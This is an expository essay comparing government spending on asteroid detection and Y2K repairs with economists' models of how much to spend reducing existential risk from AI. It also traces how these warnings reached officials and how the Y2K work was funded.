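The team estimated that finding 90 percent of the dangerous objects larger than 140 metres would cost between $236 million and $397 million and take 7 to 20 years. This would reduce casualties from about 300 a year to fewer than 30. The team scaled an American value of a statistical life of about $7 million down to $1.6 million to reflect average world income. At that value, 270 fewer casualties a year would be worth about $430 million a year, more than the total cost of the telescopes. The team's fuller calculation discounted future benefits and counted them only as astronomers found the asteroids. Every design still paid for itself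 in its first year on the central estimate of the danger, and within a year or two more on the lowest. Even if only the 155 deaths count, a complete catalogue would repay the most expensive of these searches in less than two years. NASA used a similar method when it updated the work in its *2017 Report of the NEO Science Definition Team* (2017).

The calculation leaves out the cost of deflecting an asteroid if the search finds one on its way. It also describes the benefit in a way that can mislead, because a telescope does not make an impact less likely. The National Research Council's 2010 report to Congress, *Defending Planet Earth*, compared a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which has no effect on the traffic. The search will most likely find nothing on course to hit Earth, and in that case the deaths it is credited with avoiding were never going to happen. It is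 still worth paying for, because nobody can know whether an asteroid is on course to hit without looking.

The 2010 report put the long-term average at slightly under 100 deaths a year. This is lower than NASA's figure partly because it counts only deaths, and probably also because newer surveys had found fewer middle-sized asteroids than the 2003 team assumed. At $1.6 million a life, preventing 100 deaths a year would still cover the cost of a $400 million search in about three years.

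The committee instead described the problem as "zero times infinity", a chance of almost nothing multiplied by an almost unlimited loss, and preferred to think of the spending as insurance whose premiums go entirely towards preventing the disaster. It noted that the United States spent well over $100 million a year on earthquake research and preparation, while earthquakes had killed an average of about 20 Americans a year over two centuries, with three-quarters of the deaths in the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. That is about $5 million for each average yearly death. At the same rate, 100 asteroid deaths a year worldwide would justify spending $500 million a year, but the American share of those deaths would justify only a little over $20 million.

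The committee refused to say which sum was right because it thought the question needed "a political, not a scientific, answer". It also judged the cost estimates it had commissioned for telescopes and deflection missions too crude to rely on. It told Congress that the search for asteroids at least 140 metres across could be finished soonest, perhaps by 2022, with a space telescope and a ground telescope working together. A ground telescope alone would be cheaper and could finish before 2030.

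### What the asteroid budget implies about the value of a life

The calculation can also run backwards, from what a government spent to how much it must have thought a life was worth. The economist Judith Chevalier did this for asteroids in *Existential AI risk* (2025) to test a model of AI risk from Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

She began with two yearly probabilities: one in 700,000 for an asteroid that might end civilisation, and one in 20,000 for an asteroid that would destroy a city or region. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so she took 2 percent of the smaller asteroids and added them to the civilisation-ending ones:

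1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year

She guessed that American work on planetary defence had permanently halved this risk, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. Among 340 million Americans, that would save about 4,100 lives in expectation. She generously estimated the cost at $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark was $7.5 million per life, so the United States seemed to be spending about a tenth of what its own rules for road or aircraft safety would justify.

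The calculation treats a strike on one American city as if it killed every American. Even if such a strike killed a million people, halving the risk for ten years would save only about five lives on average, so city strikes add almost nothing to the total. Counting only civilisation-ending asteroids gives about 2,400 lives saved at $1.2 million each, which is still far below the benchmark.

Other assumptions matter much more than that one, as the next table shows. Each of its last three rows changes one assumption from the row for civilisation-ending asteroids.

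| Assumption | American lives saved | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's own figures | 4,100 | $0.75 million |
| Only civilisation-ending asteroids count, and they kill all Americans | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| The benefit lasts 30 years instead of 10 | 7,300 | $0.4 million |
| Such an asteroid kills a tenth of Americans | 240 | $12 million |
| Earlier searches had already removed nine-tenths of the risk | 240 | $12 million |

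The last two assumptions are both reasonable. One in 700,000 is roughly the rate for objects a kilometre wide, and NASA's 2003 team assumed on its central estimate that such an object would be slightly too small to cause worldwide deaths. It assumed that an object about 1.6 kilometres wide would kill a tenth of humanity, and one 2.5 kilometres wide would kill 30 percent. Chevalier's conclusion that America spends too little holds only if such an impact would kill more than about a sixth of the population. By 2010 astronomers had already found nine-tenths of the asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none was on course to hit Earth. Most of the later money went towards smaller asteroids, including the DART test, which showed little about whether anyone could move an object a kilometre wide.

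In that history, the first few million dollars probably bought most of the safety, so a low average cost per life does not prove that the next billion would be good value. Chevalier acknowledged this when she assumed constant returns, meaning that each dollar buys as much safety as the one before.

The result also depends on whose lives count. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so counting everyone reduces the $12 million in either of the last two rows to about $0.5 million, well below the $1.6 million that NASA used for an average life worldwide. If the assumptions in both rows hold, the worldwide figure rises to about $5 million, and the spending no longer looks too small. Asteroid budgets are therefore only weak evidence of how much people are willing to pay to avoid extinction.

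### Jones's model of AI risk

Jones assumed that people will develop advanced AI anyway, and asked how much of their income they should spend on making it less likely to kill everyone. His model has one average person who lives through a single dangerous period, ten years in the central case, at the end of which humanity either dies out or survives. The person chooses how much of an income y to spend on safety, x, and consumes the rest, c, to maximise

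u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as x rises, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces V because it lies in the future. The best choice is the point at which the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar now equals the value of the added chance of survival.

When the sums are small, this simplifies to

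share of income to spend ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

W is the value of the lives threatened by the part of the risk that money can remove, measured in years of income. T is the length of the period in years. The effectiveness of spending, ξ (xi), is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's national income would eliminate.

Jones set the risk of extinction at 1 percent and assumed that spending could remove at most half of it. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, but he used $7.5 million because a typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left rather than 40 when the danger arrives. After discounting, that is about 120 years of average consumption, so W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. He set ξ at a half and T at 10, which makes the second term 0.2. Subtracting it from W gives an approximate answer of 40 percent of GDP.

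The simplified calculation is not valid for a number that large, because people who have given up 40 percent of their income feel the loss of each further dollar more keenly. When Jones solved the full equation, the best level of spending was 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

At his figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, 15.8 percent is about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. Even 1 percent would be about $290 billion a year, nearly three times the country's total spending on the millennium bug, without adjusting for inflation.

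The result depends heavily on the risk assumed.

| Assumed risk of extinction without spending | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Jones gave every figure except the one for 0.25 percent, which comes from solving his equation with that risk. Below a risk of about 0.24 percent, the best amount to spend in the model is nothing, because even the first dollar removes so little risk that it is worth more to the person as consumption.

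Other inputs matter less over the ranges he tried. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best share would be 5.9 percent. If spending a year's GDP removed a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best share would be 7.2 percent. If a life were valued at $5 million instead of $10 million, it would be 8.3 percent.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2 percent. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of runs and zero in a third of them. He therefore concluded only that there is a case for spending at least 1 percent.

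To show that such sums are conceivable, he pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. He admitted that nobody claims this was the right amount. The comparison is also imperfect because most of the loss came from people staying at home to protect themselves, whereas a household can't buy protection from AI for itself alone.

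Of all the inputs, ξ has the least evidence behind it. NASA's team could simulate what a telescope of a given size would find in ten years, and a firm could test a repaired program. Nobody has comparable evidence of how much an extra $100 billion of safety research would reduce the chance of a disaster. Jones's choice of a half is a guess, and a much lower guess would also be reasonable.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a similar figure by a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They compared a world with risky AI to one in which AI was certain to bring abundance but people gave up part of their consumption every year for ever. Even at a risk of about 1 percent, which they associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known sceptics, a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the danger completely. This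 is an upper limit on sensible spending, because no one can guarantee that the danger would be removed.

### Invented probabilities

The most common complaint about these calculations is that the probabilities are made up. This is least true of asteroids. The National Academies thought their estimates of the time between impacts were uncertain by about a factor of two, and anyone can check them against craters and telescope counts. For the millennium bug, engineers could measure p by testing. Senator Bennett made up his 40 percent chance of a power failure, but better evidence replaced it within months.

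The risk from AI can't be estimated by counting past events. Jones cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. His own figure was lower, at 1 percent. But a survey measures what researchers believe, and they have no record of past successes or failures with which to correct those beliefs. Chevalier asked how the public could judge whether politicians were spending enough when the probability of disaster was subjective. Jones wrote that the question at first struck him as too open-ended for standard economics.

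His defenders can reply that a government is still making a bet if it refuses to name a probability. In his model, a government that spends nothing is acting as though the risk were below about 0.24 percent, or as though the money would have almost no effect. It is fair to ask people who favour spending nothing which of these they believe and why, because both claims can be debated.

Jones's random runs are a less convincing reply, because they only show how the answer varies within a range he had to choose. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average share rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent, with no new evidence about AI.

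The Y2K experience makes the uncertainty look worse. Many well-informed people overestimated the failure rate of embedded chips by a factor of 2,000 or more. Overestimating the risk by a factor of a little over four would take Jones's answer from $4.6 trillion a year to zero. An error in the other direction would raise it by much less, because the share levels off as the risk grows. When the right decision is this sensitive to the estimate, finding out more about the risk is probably the best use of early spending. Jones's model doesn't allow for this, because it has only one decision, made before any evidence arrives. Governments can spend in stages, but waiting for evidence loses time if the danger is close.

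### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Another objection is that expected loss gives absurd answers when the possible loss has no limit. Suppose 10 trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10,000 expected lives, worth $75 billion at Jones's benchmark. The result, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could claim the whole budget, however unlikely the disaster was.

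Jones counts only people who are already alive, as the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also do in a related argument for spending on catastrophes. With 340 million Americans, a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk saves a third of a life on average and is worth about $2.5 million. His model also allocates no money to very small risks. The charge of fanaticism therefore does not really apply to his calculation, which rests on a risk of around 1 percent, much larger than the chance of a dangerous asteroid in the same ten years. The main disagreement is whether the risk is that large.

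Ignoring very small probabilities, as some people do to answer the objection, works badly because any probability looks small over a short enough period. An official who ignored yearly chances below one in 100,000 would always ignore kilometre-wide asteroids, although the chance of being hit by one is about one in 700 over a thousand years.

In *The Worst Case* (2022), the philosopher Joel Marks argued that planetary defence officials concentrate on asteroids that could destroy a city, because these are the most likely to hit, and neglect objects large enough to end civilisation. A comet ten kilometres wide might not be visible until it reached Jupiter's orbit, and could then hit Earth in less than a year. Building a spacecraft to stop it would take longer, and only a nuclear explosive would be powerful enough. Marks therefore wanted governments to keep nuclear devices ready to launch and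 to spend much more than they do now.

His logic is sound, but the expected loss he appeals to does little to support his case. NASA's 2003 team estimated that long-period comets, which arrive with little warning, cause about 10 deaths a year on average. At $1.6 million a life, that would justify spending about $17 million a year, which is probably not enough to keep a nuclear interceptor ready. Marks disputes the low ranking of comets, citing researchers who found that they hit about 100 times less often than asteroids but can carry more than 100 times the energy. Even if the danger is ten times NASA's estimate, it would justify a still modest $170 million or so a year.

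He also recognised that the weapons would be dangerous, though he thought any technology able to stop such an object would be. Ten deaths a year among 6 billion people is equivalent, in expected deaths, to a yearly chance of one in 600 million that everyone dies. If keeping the interceptors raised the yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone by more than that, they would do more harm than good. The objection about tiny probabilities is right here, because both the benefit and the harm depend on them, and nobody can estimate the chance of such a war precisely enough to know which is larger.

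### Whether extinction is the sum of its deaths

Jones and Chevalier both multiplied the value of a statistical life by the number of people who would die. Officials developed that value for small reductions in risk, such as a safer road junction, and NASA's team warned against using it for people facing certain death. Multiplying $10 million by 340 million Americans gives $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the country's yearly income. The figure makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability. A 1 percent risk is already at the edge of what the method can handle, since it implies that each American would pay $100,000 to remove it, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones dealt with this by making each dollar matter more as people became poorer, which lowered his answer from 40 percent to 15.8 percent.

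Chevalier suggested that governments may spend so little on asteroids because people do not think the death of everyone is as bad as all the separate deaths added together. She noted that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad at all. She also suggested that people may care a great deal about extinction but not press for more money because they can't judge very small probabilities. She pointed out that only 9 percent of Americans in the 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The survey does not settle the matter, since it did not ask people what they would pay, and the spending gap she was trying to explain may not exist.

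Many writers instead think such estimates are too low. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue for giving great weight to the distant future, emphasise that extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives. Adding just one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises the best spending share in Jones's model from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Jones had to choose how much weight to give that generation, because future people have no wages or purchases of safety equipment from which to estimate it.

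Jones's own calculation is easier to defend because it counts only what people would pay to stay alive themselves. A person's 1 percent chance of dying therefore counts the same whether or not everyone else would die too.

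## How a fringe warning reached governments

Congress ordered a study of the asteroid danger in 1990, thirteen years before NASA's scientists compared the lives a search could save with the price of the telescopes. It held its first hearing on Y2K in 1996, using an estimate of federal spending that was more than three times the actual cost. Good figures therefore cannot explain how either subject reached officials. Specialists had warned of both dangers for years, and most of the people they warned had ignored them or laughed. Four things helped the warnings reach governments: an insider whom officials believed, an official study, an event the public could see, and a named person in charge. Y2K had no such event, and for years no named person was in charge of the asteroid work.

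### The insiders

Robert Bemer, who wrote much of the business programming language COBOL while at IBM, added a feature in the late 1950s that let programmers store a four-digit year. According to Taylor (1999) in *Time*, programmers ignored it. Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, met with derision, and retired in 1982. In 1977 Peter de Jager, a young computer operator at IBM, told his manager that a banking system would not work in 2000, and the manager laughed.

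De Jager tried again sixteen years later with *Doomsday 2000* (1993), an article for the trade newspaper *Computerworld*. He compared his profession to a driver who can see a crash coming and can't avoid it. He thought his colleagues' reluctance to deal with the fault was a worse problem than the fault itself. According to Slate, when he asked audiences who was working on it, he felt lucky if one person in ten raised a hand. By 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year and running the first website devoted to Y2K warnings. IBM publicly acknowledged the problem that year.

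De Jager made much the same argument as Bemer, so he probably succeeded because the date was closer. In 1979 a manager could assume that by 2000 the software would be out of use or he would have left the job. By 1995 managers could no longer safely assume either.

Insiders raised the asteroid threat too. A Harvard astronomer wrote about the danger in 1941, and in the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were heading for Earth, but neither led to anything. The theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs gave the subject scientific standing. In 1980 the Nobel-winning physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported finding a thin, iridium-rich layer of rock as old as the last dinosaurs. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites, and they concluded that an asteroid about six miles wide had hit the planet.

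Some of the scientists debating that theory, which was about the past, did not want to discuss the present danger. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) is an account by a planetary scientist who took part in most of these events. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison of NASA offered a paper on the modern danger to a conference about the extinction. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion. After an appeal they allowed a poster but no talk.

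Chapman and Morrison reached politicians through a popular book, *Cosmic Catastrophes*. On 26 June 1989, a few months after it came out, Morrison spoke to about 25 congressional staff. One of them was Terry Dawson, who worked for George Brown, a Democrat on the House science committee. The professional society of aerospace engineers then lobbied for a better search for asteroids. In September 1990, at Brown's request, Dawson added a passage to a NASA bill that ordered two studies, one on finding asteroids much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

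The warning about asteroids reached Congress largely through one book, one meeting and one aide, which made the route fragile. When the Republicans took over the House in 1995, the aide, Dawson, lost his position and the subject lost its main supporter there, although the parties had never disagreed about it.

### The official studies

In 1996 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, asked the Congressional Research Service to look into Y2K. Alarmed by its findings, he wrote to President Clinton on 31 July to warn of a "time bomb". He later quoted the letter in a Senate statement, reposted as *Sen. Moynihan Warns of Y2K Catastrophe* (Nuri, 1998). In the letter he asked for a presidential aide to make sure that every federal agency, and every firm doing business with the government, had fixed its computers by 1 January 1999, leaving a year for testing. He also suggested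 that the military might take command. Clinton did not act on the letter, and a bill to set up a commission got no further.

The House had meanwhile begun its own hearings. *Year 2000 Problem* (Nunno, 1999), a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, dates the first to 16 April 1996, when members heard cost estimates of $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide. A hearing that September showed that many state governments did not understand how large the problem was. By July 1997 the Clinton administration estimated the federal cost at $2.8 billion, which several members of Congress did not believe (Washington Technology, 1997). The government eventually spent about $8.5 billion, well under the first estimate but about three times the second. The hearings produced no reliable figure, but they made officials explain themselves in public.

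In early 1997 the chairman of the Senate banking committee and Robert Bennett, a Republican senator from Utah, wrote to six financial regulators to ask what they were doing about Y2K. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem later reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sent detailed plans, while others showed little more than a general awareness of the problem. Soon after the inquiry, the banking regulators jointly issued guidelines for banks.

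Morrison led the first of the two asteroid studies, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), which was named after a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. At the rate they were then finding large asteroids, astronomers would have needed several centuries to list nearly all of them. Morrison's team proposed six new telescopes around the world, which could find up to a thousand near-Earth asteroids a month instead of a few. The team expected this to deal with about three-quarters of the danger. Most of the rest came from long-period comets.

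Two later groups found cheaper ways to search.

| Year | Proposed by | Aim | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Morrison's team | 90 percent of objects over 1 km in 25 years | $50 million to build, $10 million a year to run |
| 1995 | A team led by the geologist Eugene Shoemaker | Two-thirds of threatening objects in 10 years | About $60 million |
| 1998 | Participants at a NASA meeting | 90 percent of objects over 1 km in 20 years | About $4 million a year, plus telescope upgrades |

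NASA did not build the telescopes proposed in the first plan. It sent the second plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended not starting it because money was short. The plans were still useful when politicians suddenly wanted something done in 1998, because astronomers had already worked out what to do and roughly what it would cost. A 1981 workshop had reached similar conclusions about the danger, but it did not help in this way because Shoemaker, who had taken on too much, never finished its report.

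### The quarrel over bombs

The second study that Congress ordered, on intercepting asteroids, nearly discredited the first. In January 1992 NASA sponsored a workshop on the subject at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The most prominent participants were Edward Teller, a father of the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had championed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, which lost much of its purpose when the Cold War ended.

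Wood had argued that the main danger came from very small asteroids, which arrive often. These are similar to missiles, so many of the weapons scientists came with proposals to use anti-missile technology. Chapman and Morrison objected that small asteroids burn up harmlessly and that only those more than about 1.5 kilometres wide mattered. The Chelyabinsk explosion later showed that they had overstated their case, since it broke windows, but damage on that scale would hardly have justified a missile shield.

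Teller also wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a nuclear bomb. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report. The organisers had kept the press out, which made reporters more suspicious, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" NASA then distanced itself. In 1993 it gave Congress short versions of both reports, printed few copies and issued no press releases. Its head of space science thought the subject competed with research he preferred. Of a reported $1.5 million for improving the search, less than $500,000 was left by the time NASA distributed it.

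The astronomer Carl Sagan made a more serious objection. He feared that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Asteroids that pass close to Earth far outnumber those that hit it, so there would be many more chances to misuse the technology than occasions to need it. Sagan and Ostro (1994) thought refining estimates of the danger was well worth the small cost, but at one point Sagan even wondered whether astronomers should look for asteroids at all.

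Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* rejects the fear that asteroids could be turned into weapons. An asteroid would certainly be an awkward weapon, since it could take years to arrive, astronomers everywhere could watch it coming, and another country with the same technology might push it back. A more immediate danger seems to have been that asteroid defence would help justify other weapons. In April 1996 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese officials opposed a treaty banning nuclear tests partly because the bombs might be useful against asteroids. Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, argued that asteroid research had helped to make war in space seem legitimate.

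Lawyers disagreed about whether an asteroid defence would be legal. Two environmental lawyers concluded in 1997 that placing or testing a defence in space would probably break several treaties, although a country might have the right to act in self-defence if an asteroid were on its way. A year later an Air Force officer concluded that existing law allowed all the likely parts of a system. The question is still open. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) used the scare over asteroid 2024 YR4 to argue for international agreements that countries could put into effect immediately. The practical dispute eased because Teller stopped pressing for early experiments, and because NASA's DART spacecraft moved an asteroid in 2022 without a bomb.

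### The giggle factor

Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth object programme, recalled in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that when astronomers said dangerous asteroids could exist, "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" When Vice President Dan Quayle, already a favourite target of comedians, expressed concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists made fun of him. Lori Garver, later NASA's deputy administrator, co-wrote a 1994 book chapter, quoted in Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks*, which warned that anyone seeking government money for the subject would have to overcome the "giggle factor".

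The asteroid warning first overcame ridicule after a near miss whose danger NASA exaggerated. In 1989 astronomers found that the asteroid now called 4581 Asclepius had just passed Earth. NASA announced in a press release that it would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier, which was wrong because the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross Earth's. The story made headlines around the world, and Congress ordered its studies the following year. Even so, a survey in early 1993 found that only a quarter of Americans had heard of the danger.

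In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter, giving people a recent answer to the question Yeomans kept hearing. Astronomers put pictures on the new World Wide Web, and anyone with a small telescope could see black spots as large as Earth. Chapman thinks interest might have died without the comet. Before the impacts were over, Congress asked for the search plan that Shoemaker's team later produced. But the team took nearly a year longer than planned. By then the public had lost interest, and Congress held no hearings on the plan.

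Attention returned in 1998 with the false alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11 in March and the films *Deep Impact* in May and *Armageddon* in July. At a House hearing on 21 May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger. Chapman testified that the threat was worth thinking about but that "we can still sleep well at night" (*The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, 1998). NASA promised to carry out the search and in July announced an office for near-Earth objects.

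The films probably deserve less credit than they often get. NASA had put the goal of finding 90 percent of the largest asteroids into its strategic plan before the scare or either film. The publicity made the subject familiar and the goal harder to neglect, even though *Armageddon*, with an asteroid the size of Texas, was almost entirely inaccurate. But NASA's spending on the search stayed at around $4 million a year for another decade.

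After the public stopped ridiculing the asteroid threat, some scientists still resisted work on it because they did not regard looking for dangerous asteroids as science. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, this was the main reason the National Academies left the subject out of the surveys they write every ten years to guide NASA's planetary research. They first included it in 2022.

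### A person in charge

The Y2K campaigners had a fixed deadline instead of an event, but for a long time nobody in the government was responsible for meeting it. Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997) reported that in July 1997 House leaders of both parties wanted a Y2K "czar" because they thought the White House budget office was supervising the agencies badly. Bennett made the same request in a letter to Clinton that November. Clinton set up a council in February 1998, and he and Vice President Al Gore telephoned John Koskinen to ask him to run it.

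Koskinen had been the budget office's deputy director for management and had coordinated the agencies during the government shutdowns of 1995. Koskinen (2020) said that he may have been "the only one willing to take the job". Government Executive's *Y2K Czar Speaks Out* (1998) reports that officials had begun to fear for their reputations, which helps to explain both the appointment and the shortage of volunteers. He started on 9 March, more than nineteen months after Moynihan's letter. By then, nearly half the time between the letter and 1 January 2000 had passed.

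With the president's backing, Koskinen could call any agency, but he had no power over private companies. He organised industries into working groups and tried to "energize people's own self-interest", as he put it in Federal News Network's *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity* (2010). Bennett thought this too weak and wanted the council to have real power.

Bennett had a similar problem in the Senate because his subcommittee covered only finance. Companies outside banking told investors very little about Y2K, and some privately told his staff that they would rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. On 2 April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee, with Bennett as chairman and the Democrat Christopher Dodd as vice chairman. The committee could not write laws, so Senate leaders chose members who also sat on committees that could.

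This agreement was unusual in a year that ended with the House impeaching Clinton. The Australian researchers Aidan Davison and John Phillimore, whose work Slate described, gave several reasons. The problem had a known end date. The computer industry was used to constant upgrades, and the repairs only sped them up. People saw the bug as a design error, so nobody had to defend or give up a way of life, as people do in arguments over climate change. The parties also shared the risk, since Republicans ran Congress and Democrats ran the White House, and voters would probably have blamed both.

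Bennett and Dodd worked to keep the issue bipartisan. In *The Y2K Committee*, Bennett (2000) told the Senate that Republican and Democratic staff had shared an office and worked together every day. Despite agreement about the problem, Congress was divided over how to fund the response. Route Fifty's *President makes year 2000 stump speech* (1998) reported that conservative House Republicans wanted cuts elsewhere to cover any emergency money.

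### The cost of alarm

To get attention, campaigners described the worst that could happen, and some people believed them. De Jager (1997), in *You've got to be Kidding!*, asked readers to imagine every unrepaired program stopping at once, with no air traffic, no lights and no deliveries to shops. In a *Time* and CNN poll in January 1999, 9 percent of Americans expected the world as they knew it to end. Forty-seven percent thought they might take extra cash out of the bank, 33 percent thought they might stockpile food and water, and 13 percent thought they might arm themselves with a shotgun.

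Some people made their own preparations. Michigan Public's *Y2K seems like a joke now* describes a California programmer who bought a mobile home, a generator and a year's supply of dried food, and was shopping for a handgun. The religious writer Gary North ran a popular website predicting collapse. LA Weekly observed that he was harder to dismiss because others shared his pessimism.

Bank withdrawals worried officials most, because enough frightened customers could cause a crisis even if every computer worked. Koskinen responded by publishing regular progress reports from January 1999. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he recalled that the oil and gas industry feared causing panic by admitting it was only 40 percent finished. He replied that people would trust the figure because it was unflattering, and would then believe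 the industry when it said the work was done. Alan Greenspan also gave reassuring assessments, which Bennett's committee credited with discouraging stockpiling.

Politicians found it harder to lower the alarm than to raise it. In October 1997 Moynihan cited *The Economist* in telling the Senate that much of the outcry was overstated, but a year later he warned that failure to fix the bug "could be catastrophic". When Bennett began telling audiences in late 1999 that the United States would probably have no serious trouble, some listeners quoted his earlier speeches back at him.

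Astronomers' false alarms did not last as long. In December 1989 a Chinese news agency mistranslated an American story and announced that an asteroid was about to hit China, causing some panic before it withdrew the report. In 1992 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, roughly calculated that Comet Swift–Tuttle had a one in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth early in the 22nd century. Yeomans showed that Earth was safe, and *Newsweek* put the argument on its cover.

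Marsden also raised the 1997 XF11 alarm. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, describes how Marsden announced it without asking any outside scientist to check, and had held back some of the observations they would have needed. Astronomers lost some credibility, but no government spent money on defences because of the alarm. Astronomers handled two similar cases more carefully the following year. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, still expected exaggerated or misunderstood predictions to be the most likely kind of "impact event" that people would face.

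### Who stood to gain

De Jager sold advertising on his website, and the American Stock Exchange listed an index of Y2K companies under his name. Bemer became an officer of his own Y2K software firm. De Jager replied that he did not own a single share in any Y2K company and never mentioned a supplier from the stage. That is only a partial answer, because public worry was good for his lectures and his advertising whichever firm did the repairs. It counts for more that both men gave their warnings in the 1970s, when there was no money in it. (Consultants who came later and sold needless work are a different matter.)

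Critics accused astronomers of wanting new telescopes, and Morrison's team had asked for six. But there was little money in the subject. In the late 1990s NASA was spending less than $2 million a year on searches, from a small fund that other astronomers were also competing for, and private donors paid most of the cost of one leading programme. The Shoemakers reported receiving nothing from NASA in the year they discovered the comet that hit Jupiter. Chapman pointed out that he had never had any funding to study the danger.

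The charge against the weapons scientists has better support, because Wood's mistake about small asteroids favoured the technology they already had. They argued that the danger justified insurance, and a 1996 Air Force study called its plan "Catastrophic Health Insurance for Planet Earth". The military was most useful in searching for asteroids, which had been far less disputed. By mid-1998 a programme in New Mexico, supported by the Defense Department, was making more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects.

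## How governments paid for Y2K repairs

The US government spent about $8.5 billion on Y2K repairs, mostly from agencies' ordinary budgets. Congress added an emergency fund only in October 1998, after agencies had been paying for the work for three budget years. By then the expected cost had more than doubled, and the House had spent the summer arguing about whether a problem with a date known in advance counted as an emergency.

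### An estimate made before the counting

In February 1997 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave Congress its first estimate for federal Y2K repairs, $2.3 billion over the five years to 2000. According to OMB's *Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000* (1997), agencies would pay with money taken from other planned work, such as modernisation, because it made no sense to upgrade a system that was going to fail.

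The timetable in the same document helps to explain why the figure was too low. Agencies were due to finish listing their systems in March 1997 and planning the repairs in June, so in February they were estimating costs before they knew the size of the job. OMB called the estimates preliminary. The estimates also left out replacements that agencies would have bought anyway and the federal share of the cost of repairing state computers that ran federal programmes, such as the $200 million in the president's 1998 budget to help states fix their unemployment insurance systems.

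Nextgov's *Year 2000 solutions are fighting time and money* (1997) described Gartner's $30 billion estimate as widely cited. The House had heard the same figure in 1996. The final bill was nearly four times OMB's first estimate and less than a third of Gartner's.

| Fiscal year (starts the previous October) | Estimate in February 1997 | Estimate in December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $58 million | $65 million |
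| 1997 | $529 million | $815 million |
| 1998 | $826 million | $2,622 million |
| 1999 | $478 million | $4,130 million |
| 2000 | $111 million | $751 million |
| Total | $2,292 million | $8,382 million |

The later figures come from OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). The first total includes $291 million of defence spending that nobody had assigned to a year. Agencies spent half the money in fiscal 1999. In 1997 they had expected spending to peak in fiscal 1998 and then fall, because they planned to finish rewriting programs by December 1998.

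Jacob Lew, the director of OMB, explained the increase in June 1999 at the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Joint Hearing on Federal Agency Y2K Spending* (1999). Agencies had at first thought the problem lay mainly in mainframe computers and old software, but then found it in desktop computers, telephone equipment and embedded chips as well. The Department of Health and Human Services, which pays for Medicare, raised its estimate from $91 million to $807 million. The Treasury, which includes the tax service, raised its estimate from $319 million to $1.7 billion.

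### The quarrel over the word "emergency"

Congress had limits on yearly spending, so new money normally required an equal cut elsewhere unless Congress declared it an emergency. In June 1998 the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, labelled about $4 billion of Y2K money as emergency spending. Its chairman, Bob Livingston, called the bug a "once in a lifetime emergency situation", as Government Executive's *GOP truce collapses over Y2K spending* (1998) reported.

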